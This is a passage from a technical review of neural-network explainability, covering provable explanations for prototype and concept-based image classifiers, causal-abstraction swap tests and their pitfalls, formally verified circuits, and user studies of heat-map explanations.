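None of these changes helps much if the features mean nothing to the reader. Kolárik and colleagues illustrate the different kinds of explanation with a model of heart-attack risk. A doctor can compare a range for age or cholesterol with medical knowledge, but can't do the same with a range for the brightness of a single pixel. Software can draw the held pixels on top of the image, but the user still has to guess what they depict, as with a saliency map.

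## Proofs stated over concepts instead of pixels

To make proofs readable, several groups have stated them over later layers of the network instead of pixels. Each unit in these layers represents similarity to a known example or the strength of a named concept. The proof then covers only the head, the part of the network after those units, and the reader has to trust that each unit means what its label suggests.

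### The penguin with a royal beak

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. In the original design, ProtoPNet, an encoder turns the image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. A prototype is a patch from a training image that the training procedure picked as typical of a class. The network measures how similar every patch is to every prototype. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and a weighted sum of the activations gives the class scores. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the user a fixed number of prototypes, typically ten, with the highest activations.

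Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented example in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* to show how this can mislead. In the example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The prototypes have names only to help the reader, since training doesn't produce names.

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
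|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network outputs "royal". If the explanation shows only one prototype, it is the royal beak, with an activation of 8, which implies that no other activation is above 8. Image 2 fits the same explanation, but it scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network outputs "emperor".

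Soria and colleagues' remedy is the Abductive Latent Explanation (ALE), a set of facts about the internal representation that provably determines the class. We can find one for image 1 by adding prototypes in order of activation. With only the royal beak held at 8, the other activations could be anywhere from 0 to 8. The worst case for "royal" puts the first three prototypes at 8 and the crests at 0, which gives 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal", so the beak isn't enough. Adding the next prototype, the neck patch at 3, limits the remaining activations to at most 3. The worst case is then 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so these two prototypes are sufficient.

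The neck patch, the second item in the explanation, is evidence for an emperor penguin. It is included only because it puts a limit on everything below it. A reader could easily mistake it for a reason to predict "royal".

### Bounds from distances

The limit in the penguin example comes from ranking the activations. Soria and colleagues also derive limits from the distances between patches and prototypes. For a patch z and prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

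|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and the royal and emperor beak prototypes are 5 apart, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak. Similarity falls as distance grows, so this also gives a range for the patch's similarity to the emperor beak without measuring it. A second method uses the patch's known distances to two prototypes. The patch must lie where two spheres around those prototypes intersect, and a smaller sphere around the intersection gives a range for the patch's distance to every other prototype.

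The head is a weighted sum, so the program doesn't need a solver. For each rival class, it sets every activation to the end of its range that most favours the rival, then compares the scores. It adds patch-prototype pairs until the predicted class outscores every rival, then removes any unnecessary pairs. As with bound propagation, the ranges can be too wide and the final set larger than necessary.

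An ALE covers every possible image whose internal representation meets the stated conditions, however much its pixels differ from the original's, whereas FAME's proofs covered only small changes to the pixels. But people can't tell by looking at a new photograph whether it meets the conditions, because the conditions are exact similarity scores computed by the network.

### Hundreds of prototypes

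Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of the explanations, measured in prototypes for ranking and in patch-prototype pairs for the triangle inequality.

| Dataset | Ranking, correct predictions | Ranking, wrong predictions | Triangle inequality, correct | Triangle inequality, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
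| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9 | none sampled | 6 | none sampled |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

Ten prototypes are usually too few. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's own explanations for these models are misleading. That is plausible for the birds but goes beyond the evidence for the cars, where correct predictions needed 12 on average, so many images could have needed fewer than ten. Wrong predictions need larger sets, and for misclassified birds, explanations built with the triangle inequality needed all 98,000 pairs. An unusually long explanation might therefore be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

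As Soria and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can read an explanation with hundreds or thousands of parts. They treat this as a finding about prototype networks, whose claim to be interpretable rests on showing a few examples. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity differently and found large differences between designs. These are the results for birds, using ranking:

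| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

In ProtoPNet, every prototype has some influence on every class, so the proof has to limit all of them. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and most are zero, so far fewer prototypes could overturn the decision. Its average is 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so some images still need many more. Ranking took about a second per bird image. The sphere method took 41 minutes on average for ProtoPNet, and the distance-based methods timed out for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

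### Proofs over unnamed units

Most image networks have no prototypes. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, give a similar guarantee for any network whose last layer is a weighted sum of activations between 0 and 1. Let Δᵢ be the weight of activation i for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival, and let b be the corresponding difference in the constant terms. If the set S is held at its values vᵢ, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

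b + Σ (i in S) vᵢΔᵢ + Σ (i not in S) min(0, Δᵢ).

If this is positive for every rival, S is sufficient. The deletion algorithm can use this test in place of a verifier.

The guarantee is exact, but it requires activations to stay below 1, which excludes many current networks because their activations have no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from data, which would weaken the proof to a statistical guarantee. They also call each activation a "concept" without requiring that it mean anything to a person. To make the result readable, they use integrated gradients or a related method to map the pixels that contributed to the held activations. The proof doesn't cover this heat map, because changing only the pixels that aren't highlighted could still change the activations and therefore the decision.

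### Keeping and erasing named concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start from a list of ordinary words. For one image, they take the encoder's activations and consider every way of keeping some of the listed concepts and erasing the others. The two kinds of explanation then carry over from features to concepts, again with nothing redundant in the set:

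- abductive: if the set is kept, the head gives the original output whichever other concepts are erased
- contrastive: erasing concepts in the set, with all the others kept, can change the output.

The guarantee ranges over combinations of erasures from one image's activations. It doesn't cover other images, even ones that contain the same concepts.

The concept vectors come from CLIP, a network that links images and text, so nobody has to collect example photographs for each concept. The researchers insert a word into dozens of captions such as "a photo of a {}", run them through CLIP's text encoder and average the results. They also fit linear maps from the image network's activations to CLIP's and back. A program can then move an image's activations into CLIP's space, erase concepts there, move the activations back and run the image network's head on them.

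Erasing is harder than it sounds, because concept vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for snow is (1, 0), the vector for trees is (0.6, 0.8), and an image's activations are (2, 1). Multiplying these out gives both concepts a score of 2. If we erase snow by subtracting its part, we get (0, 1), and the score for trees falls to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods that deal with this in different ways:

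- Ortho, their own method, makes the smallest change that sets the erased scores to zero and leaves the other listed scores alone. In the example it gives (0, 2.5), which keeps trees at 2 by more than doubling the second activation.
- SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. The rewriting can change the output even when nothing is erased. This happened so often with one network, VGG19, that the researchers dropped the method there.
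- LEACE uses labelled data to find the smallest adjustment after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. Its computations were so slow that the searches found no abductive explanations within their limits.

### One forward pass

If an explanation contains ten of 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁰ ways to keep or erase the rest. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it gives the original output with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes that output. They then need to run the head only once, with every concept outside the explanation erased.

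The assumption fails if a concept counts against the output. Suppose the toy wolf classifier also had a concept "collar" with a weight of −1, and a photograph shows snow, trees, pointed ears and a collar. The sum is 3, so the output is "wolf". If we keep only snow and trees, the sum is still 3, and the set passes the single check. But if we restore the collar, the sum falls to 2 and the output becomes "not wolf", so snow and trees aren't sufficient.

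To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images, tried each on five images, and restored ten randomly chosen concepts one by one. The output stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these checks, depending on the network and the group of images. They take this as support for the assumption "in a probabilistic sense", but each failed check is a counterexample to the claim that an explanation is sufficient. For correctly classified cars, 27.8% of checks failed, so the explanation was insufficient in at least that share of the tested cases. For rivers that a network mistook for cropland, the share was at least 47.5%. These abductive explanations are therefore well tested but, unlike an ALE, unproven.

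Contrastive explanations are better supported. A single run can establish that erasing the whole set of concepts changes the output for this image's activations. Canizales and colleagues also prove that this check identifies the smallest-by-removal sets without assuming monotonicity, as long as it is applied to every smaller subset too. One of their programs does this by working upwards from single concepts. Another shrinks a large set by removing one concept at a time, and without monotonicity it could miss a smaller set inside the one it reports.

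### Deer, ships and a fairy

Canizales and colleagues tested three networks on RIVAL-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. They explained a network's decisions on groups of images it treated alike, such as all the car images it classified correctly.

A single image can have a huge number of explanations. With Ortho, one program found an average of 548 abductive explanations for each correctly classified car, and over 10,000 for each lake that VGG19 mistook for pasture. But a few explanations recur across many images. In most groups, a set of ten or fewer explanations included at least one for every image. The researchers had first removed the images that the list of concepts couldn't explain at all, which were those whose output stayed the same when they erased the entire list.

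Some explanations suggest that a model relies on the background. "Forest" alone was sufficient for "deer" on some images, and "harbour" was sufficient for "ship", much as snow was for the wolf classifier. Others are baffling. The five most widely applicable explanations for one group of satellite images of cropland included "fairy" and "coal", and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

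Canizales and colleagues present such cases as a way to detect spurious reasoning, but the concepts may also be misnamed. Cropland seen from a satellite doesn't contain fairies, so the vector for "fairy" was probably a direction that matters to the network but represents something else, such as a texture or a colour. One could test whether "forest" is a real shortcut by pasting the deer onto other backgrounds and running the network again.

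### What the guarantees assume

All of these methods assume, as in the fairy example, that a vector represents the concept it is named for, and none of them proves it. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, warn that concepts taken from CLIP can be imprecise for similar terms that differ only slightly in appearance, such as "circle" and "octagon". If the vector for "octagon" also responds to circles, even a correct proof that "red and octagon" guarantees "stop sign" would be about roughly round red signs. Prototypes have the same weakness, because a person has to decide what a patch of a penguin has in common with the patches that resemble it.

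Canizales and colleagues also assume that erasing a concept removes it and nothing else. They checked this with linear probes on hand-picked images. On images with wheels, erasing "wheels" lowered the "wheels" probe's score only from 0.92 to 0.79, and erasing "ears" lowered the same score to 0.84. Converting to CLIP's space and back causes part of the drop. For VGG19, this conversion alone cut the score for horns from 0.99 to 0.44, and erasing horns then lowered it to 0.28. If traces of an erased concept still reach the head, a set of concepts can pass as sufficient because of concepts outside it.

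The last assumption is that the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the list for the toy classifier has trees and pointed ears but not snow. In a photograph with all three, nobody erases the snow, so either trees or ears alone are enough to keep the output at "wolf". The two abductive explanations are therefore {trees} and {ears}. Both are correct for this list, but neither includes snow, which the classifier requires for every "wolf" output. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck, the decision uses information that the named concepts don't show.

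Canizales and colleagues call the choice of concept list an open problem. They test a list by erasing every concept on it and counting how often the output changes. With CLIP as the classifier and a list of 150 well-chosen words, the output changed for at least 75% of the RIVAL-10 images. But the test shows only that the listed concepts matter. The list without snow also passes, because the sum falls to 2 when trees and ears are both erased.

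Completeness is easier to measure when an algorithm finds the concepts. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats the concepts as a code from which a decoder rebuilds the model's activations. It proves that the error in the rebuilt activations limits the difference between the outputs computed from the concepts and the model's own outputs. A small error would rule out a missing concept such as "snow", though someone would still have to name the concepts.

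### Explaining the rule first and the images second

Neuro-symbolic systems have named symbols by design. They use a neural network to recognise things and a program with explicit rules to reason about them. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain such systems by working backwards from the program's answer. They first find a set of symbols that forces the answer, but would no longer force it if any symbol were removed. They then find a sufficient set of pixels for each of those symbols.

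In their example, the system sees six handwritten binary digits and has to decide whether the number abc is greater than xyz. The network reads 000 and 101, and the program applies the rule

4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z.

The answer is "no" whenever a = 0 and x = 1, because the left side is then at most 3 and the right side is at least 4. The other four digits can't change the answer, so only the images of a and x need a proof over pixels. Together, the two steps guarantee the answer for every set of six images that matches the pixels that were held fixed, provided the network reads each image separately.

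Splitting the work also keeps the networks small. In one task, the system had to find the shortest path from an actor to a flag on a grid of 25 cells while avoiding ghosts. On average, the program's answer depended on fewer than five cells, and the final explanation contained about 1,600 of the 10,000 pixels. The explanation took about eight minutes to compute and holds for all possible values of the other pixels. Running SHAP on the whole system took almost 21 hours per explanation and spread the scores over all 25 cells. A purely neural network for the same task was too large for the verifier and only 89% accurate, compared with 100% for the combined system.

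The system learned to read the images only from feedback on whether its final answers were right. This is fairly safe in the binary task, because a network that swapped 0 and 1 would get the comparisons backwards. It isn't safe for the self-driving car that confused pedestrians with red lights. The same method could prove that the "red light" symbol made the car stop and that certain pixels activated the symbol, but those pixels would show a pedestrian.

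## Whether a correct formula describes the internal computation

In a neuro-symbolic system, the program runs the same rule that appears in the explanation. An ordinary network has no such program, so a formula can provably give the network's output on every input and still describe steps that the network never performs.

Many mechanisms can compute the same function, so a formula that agrees with a network on every possible input may not describe how the network computes its output. Some people would say that this doesn't matter. They would call the formula as faithful as an explanation can be, because it predicts every decision the network makes, including what it would have decided if the input had been different.

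### Swapping a hidden value

The two networks, A and B, share the toy wolf rule, snow and (trees or ears). A's hidden layer computes "trees or ears", while B's computes "snow and trees" and "snow and ears" separately.

A swap test can tell the networks apart. We run each network on a photograph with trees only, (0,1,0), and save its hidden values. We then run it on a photograph with snow only, (1,0,0), but overwrite its hidden values with the saved ones. If the network follows the steps of the formula, it takes snow from the second photograph and "trees or ears" from the first, so its output should change to 1.

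| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values for (0,1,0) | trees or ears = 1 | snow and trees = 0, snow and ears = 0 |
| Hidden values for (1,0,0) | trees or ears = 0 | snow and trees = 0, snow and ears = 0 |
| Output for (1,0,0) after the swap | 1 | 0 |

Network A behaves as predicted and B doesn't. A better method of reading B's hidden layer wouldn't help, because the layer holds the same two zeros for a photograph with only trees as for an empty one. B would pass a test based on the longer formula "(snow and trees) or (snow and ears)", which is logically equivalent to the shorter one. Programs that extract formulas usually simplify them at the end, so the simplified formula may not follow the network's steps even if the original did.

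Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. They need two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i,

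τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i).

The most common change is the swap, which researchers call an interchange intervention. Under the strict definition, an algorithm either is or isn't a causal abstraction of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes partial explanations hard to judge. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

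Trained networks rarely keep one step of an algorithm in one neuron. A tester therefore looks for a mapping φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, one or more of which might represent the step. To make the swap, the tester applies φ to both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one set to the other, and converts the result back with the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, learns φ by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

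Geiger and colleagues describe a case where this approach worked. A network had learned to detect when two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers couldn't find those comparisons in any set of neurons, but they found them after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

It is harder to decide how much rewriting to allow. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit in which one unit compares the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit compares the second pair, but checking whether the two units agree gives that comparison, so a suitable mapping makes the circuit an instance of the natural algorithm. One could reasonably say that the mapping performed part of the computation.

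### Several accounts that all pass

Méloux and colleagues, who found tens of thousands of interpretations of one tiny "exclusive or" network, also applied swap tests to it. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different places, not counting those that were narrower versions of others.

The researchers then trained many more small networks on simple logic gates. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect fit of this kind. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of fits rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of fits, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off at four gates.

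Choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the options to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more neuron. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If an explanation predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it, the existence of another that does the same may not be a problem. But accepting this means giving up the claim that an explanation that passes the tests is *the* mechanism.

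### A mapping that can fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that solves that task.

Network B shows why the assumptions matter. It failed because its hidden layer kept no information about the trees. Networks with continuous activations seldom lose information so completely. Suppose B's hidden values also included tiny fractions, too small to affect the output, that differed for each of the eight inputs. An unrestricted φ could use the fractions to identify the photograph and look up the value of "trees or ears". After the swap, φ could convert the result back to whatever hidden values produce the output that the formula predicts. B would then pass every swap, although it computes its answer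 as before.

The proof assumes that each input produces a distinct state at every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and have enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and its possible inputs must be ones that could in principle be listed. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close enough to meeting these conditions.

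Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers tested the Pythia family of language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one hidden step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible neural network as φ, the swap accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The researchers measured this on held-out examples, so the usual precaution against overfitting didn't prevent it.

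The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, the language-model results show that learning one can be easy. A high swap score obtained with a powerful mapping is therefore almost no evidence that the formula describes the network's internal computation, unless the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

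### Limiting the mapping

One reply to this objection is to restrict φ to rotations or other linear functions, as most researchers do. In the Pythia experiments, this restriction made the test informative again. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

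The restriction to linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's position as a magnitude. In August 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a step of an algorithm had a non-linear form. Testers who allow only linear mappings will miss any such step, but without the restriction they can find any algorithm they look for, whether or not the network uses it.

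Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can give misleading results too. A linear mapping can combine two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that pushes the output towards some answer. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes the property appear to control the answer.

We can build such a case from network B. Call its hidden values p for "snow and trees" and q for "snow and ears", and let it output "wolf" when p + q is greater than 0.5. Add a third unit, r, which is 1 when there are trees or ears, and connect it to nothing further on. The network's decisions don't change. Now choose the coordinates p − 2r, q and r, and swap only r. Holding p − 2r fixed means that

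new p = old p + 2 × (new r − old r).

For the snow-only photograph, p and r are both 0. Copying r = 1 from the photograph with trees raises p to 2, and the output becomes "wolf", as the formula's steps predict. Every swap into a snowy photograph now gives the predicted output. A tester who used only snowy photographs would conclude that B computes "trees or ears" and uses the result, but B never uses r. Swaps into photographs without snow would reveal the mistake, because they also produce "wolf".

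Sutter and colleagues found this kind of illusion in pretrained language models. In one test, they made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject decided whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "man" went with "is" and "woman" with "are". No competent model of English follows that rule.

The other example is more worrying because it looked plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. A published benchmark included the hypothesis that language models do the same. If they do, replacing the "carry" in this sum with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone could not reliably produce this change, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates could.

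But when the researchers deleted both of those directions from the layer, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the directions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Changing the same "carry" direction could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry wouldn't do.

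Restricting φ to rotations makes these illusions harder to produce, though Sutter and colleagues prove that they remain possible under stricter conditions. A further check is to look at where ordinary inputs lie. The models do follow subject-verb number agreement, and for that rule each input already lay in the region that produces its own output. For the two illusions, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

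Some researchers don't accept that using an idle direction makes an explanation wrong. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over swaps that activate normally dormant pathways. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. *Position* (2026) makes the more modest demand that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that a swap doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

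### Circuits with provable guarantees

Swap tests, like the fidelity tests for extracted formulas, sample a limited number of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced sampling with proof for one part of the problem, finding the circuit that produces a network's behaviour. They isolate a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values, which is called patching, and prove two things about the result.

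The first guarantee covers the inputs. For every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples,

|circuit's output for z − network's output for z| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. To prove this, the program builds a combined network from the original and a copy of the circuit, feeds both the same input, and has a verifier bound the difference between their outputs.

The second guarantee covers the patching. Setting the other parts to zero is arbitrary, and the circuit might match the network only for that choice. The program therefore proves that, on the chosen examples, the circuit stays within δ of the network for any values of the other parts that some input in a stated region could produce.

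Hadad and colleagues used the same search to find circuits in two ways, by proving that they meet the first guarantee and by checking them on sampled inputs, and compared the results. Circuit size is the average number of neurons for the digits and the average number of convolutional filters for the rest.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that stayed within δ | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time for a proved circuit |
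|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

Most circuits found by sampling failed on some inputs close to the examples used to find them. Fixing this added only a few components per circuit but lengthened the search from under a second to minutes. Many circuits also failed the second guarantee. Of those found with the other parts set to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% met it, depending on the dataset. These results are all for small image networks, because the verifiers can't yet handle large current models.

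The researchers also prove results about how small the circuits are. A circuit that breaks whenever one component is removed may still contain two that could be removed together without breaking it. Their search avoids this if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. That holds when the circuit has both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from the patching region also counts as possible.

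None of this proves what the components compute. In a small example from Hadad and colleagues, six units feed an "exclusive or", and the whole network outputs its second input, x₂. One unit copies x₂, and that unit alone is a perfect circuit. Two other units, which compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", also form a perfect circuit, and neither can be removed. Both circuits reproduce the network's output for every possible input, but they correspond to different explanations of how the network gets its answer. A proof can establish that a part of the network is enough to reproduce the output. Someone still has to work out what that part does, and whether the network relies on it more than on another part that is also sufficient.

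### When the mechanism matters

A person contesting one decision may need to know only how the network behaves. Proven sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so they are the same for networks A and B. If A and B decided loan applications, a rejected applicant would need to change the same facts under either. Knowing the order in which the network combined those facts wouldn't help the applicant appeal.

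Knowing the mechanism is most useful when people want to predict behaviour on untested inputs. Suppose A and B use the Łukasiewicz versions of "and" and "or", and a foggy photograph scores 0.7 for snow and 0.5 each for trees and ears.

Network A: 0.5 or 0.5 = 1, and then 0.7 and 1 = 0.7

Network B: 0.7 and 0.5 = 0.2, twice, and then 0.2 or 0.2 = 0.4

With a threshold of 0.5, A outputs "wolf" and B doesn't, although they agree on every input of 0 and 1. Someone who knew the steps each network computes could have predicted this difference. Knowing the steps also helps with repairs. An engineer who wants B to stop using trees can delete the unit for "snow and trees", but deleting A's only hidden unit would also stop A from using the ears.

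Someone who defends behavioural evidence can rightly answer that the formula was checked only on 0 and 1, and that a proof over the whole range of scores would have caught the fog case. Where such a proof is feasible, it is better evidence than a swap test. But it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and it usually isn't feasible for large networks. Past outputs alone also can't help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that don't exist yet. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that reverse-engineering language models might help with this.

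Geiger and colleagues also think that the value of these explanations is best judged by how well they generalise and predict. This suggests a stricter test than a high swap score, which is to use the proposed mechanism to predict what the network will do on a new kind of input and then run the network. If the prediction is right, there is some reason to trust the explanation, even if others fit equally well. The "carry" found in Llama would be a poor guide, since the model adds almost as well without it.

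We don't yet know whether people can get such accounts for large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was focusing more on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Its main goal had been to understand networks' mechanisms fully. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is hopeful about reaching that full understanding. He argues that older image networks looked tangled mainly because of flaws in their design and in the tools for studying them, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If he is right, the individual steps will be easier to name, but researchers would still have to show how they combine.

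## Whether people can use these explanations

Even a complete account of a network's steps is useful only if people can draw correct conclusions from it. Most experiments on whether people can do this have tested heat maps or concepts, and there is much less evidence about formulas.

### What to measure

Researchers can ask people to predict a model's output on new inputs, to tell its correct outputs from its errors, or to find a bias the researchers planted. They can also check whether people rely on the model to the right degree. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, counts both overreliance, which is failing to notice the errors in a faulty output, and underreliance, which is rejecting an output that has no errors.

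Other studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. For FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked volunteers how interpretable its concepts looked. Neither study can show whether anyone understood the model correctly. Elisha and colleagues went beyond opinions with ConEx by having people match highlighted concepts to explanations, but this tests whether people recognise a concept, not whether they can predict the model.

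People's ratings of explanations may not reflect how much the explanations help them perform a task. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), some users got explanations they could act on, some got placebo explanations and some got none. The actionable explanations improved people's performance, but a survey alone might have suggested that all three conditions were equally good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes trust, which it describes as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, which it measures by how often people use the system's predictions.

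Two medical studies show why people's trust in a model has to be compared with the model's accuracy. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box drawn on the image plus a written report as the best explanation. Across all the types of explanation, half the participants trusted false diagnoses. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found the heat maps too broad. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust, which would be a problem only if the model was usually right.

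### Predicting a model from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran one of the largest experiments on prediction, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. Some also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map might give away the answer. The researchers defined an explanation's "utility" as the group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so a utility above 1 means that the explanations helped.

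The study used three tasks. In the first, a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the image background. Without heat maps, people predicted its output 56%, 66% and 63% of the time in the three rounds. With Grad-CAM maps, they reached 78%, 86% and 84%. This gives a utility of 1.34, which is average accuracy with the maps divided by average accuracy without them. In the second task, telling apart two families of leaves, the best heat maps had a utility of 1.13. In the third, telling red foxes from kit foxes, no method helped. After screening, only about 30 people remained per method and task, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

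Methods that did well on the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, weren't more useful to people and were, if anything, slightly less useful. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a test with people. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion test has known flaws.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because the highlighted parts of the two species look alike, so knowing where to look isn't enough.

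### Spotting errors

In *HIVE* (2021), 950 online participants in 19 studies judged explanations of image classifiers. In one task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was right. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet's prototypes, participants believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

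In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. Guessing would give 25%.

| Explanation | Right choices when the model was correct |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% |
| BagNet (sums evidence from small image regions) | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree (a decision tree of prototypes) | 33.8% |

When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM's result fell to 26.4%, so the maps gave people almost no help in finding the correct species. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants couldn't use their own knowledge, and did not test a group without explanations. The results therefore don't show whether the explanations made people more likely to believe wrong predictions.

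The comparison may also be unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, although many of these models don't work that way. *HIVE* left out technical details after pilot studies to keep the task manageable.

### Concepts against heat maps

The experiment with captioned photographs tested people only on heat maps. When Fel and colleagues tested their method CRAFT on Colin and colleagues' three tasks, they also gave people concepts to interpret. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the wolf and fox tasks with 465 people and got very different results for the same method. The table gives utilities.

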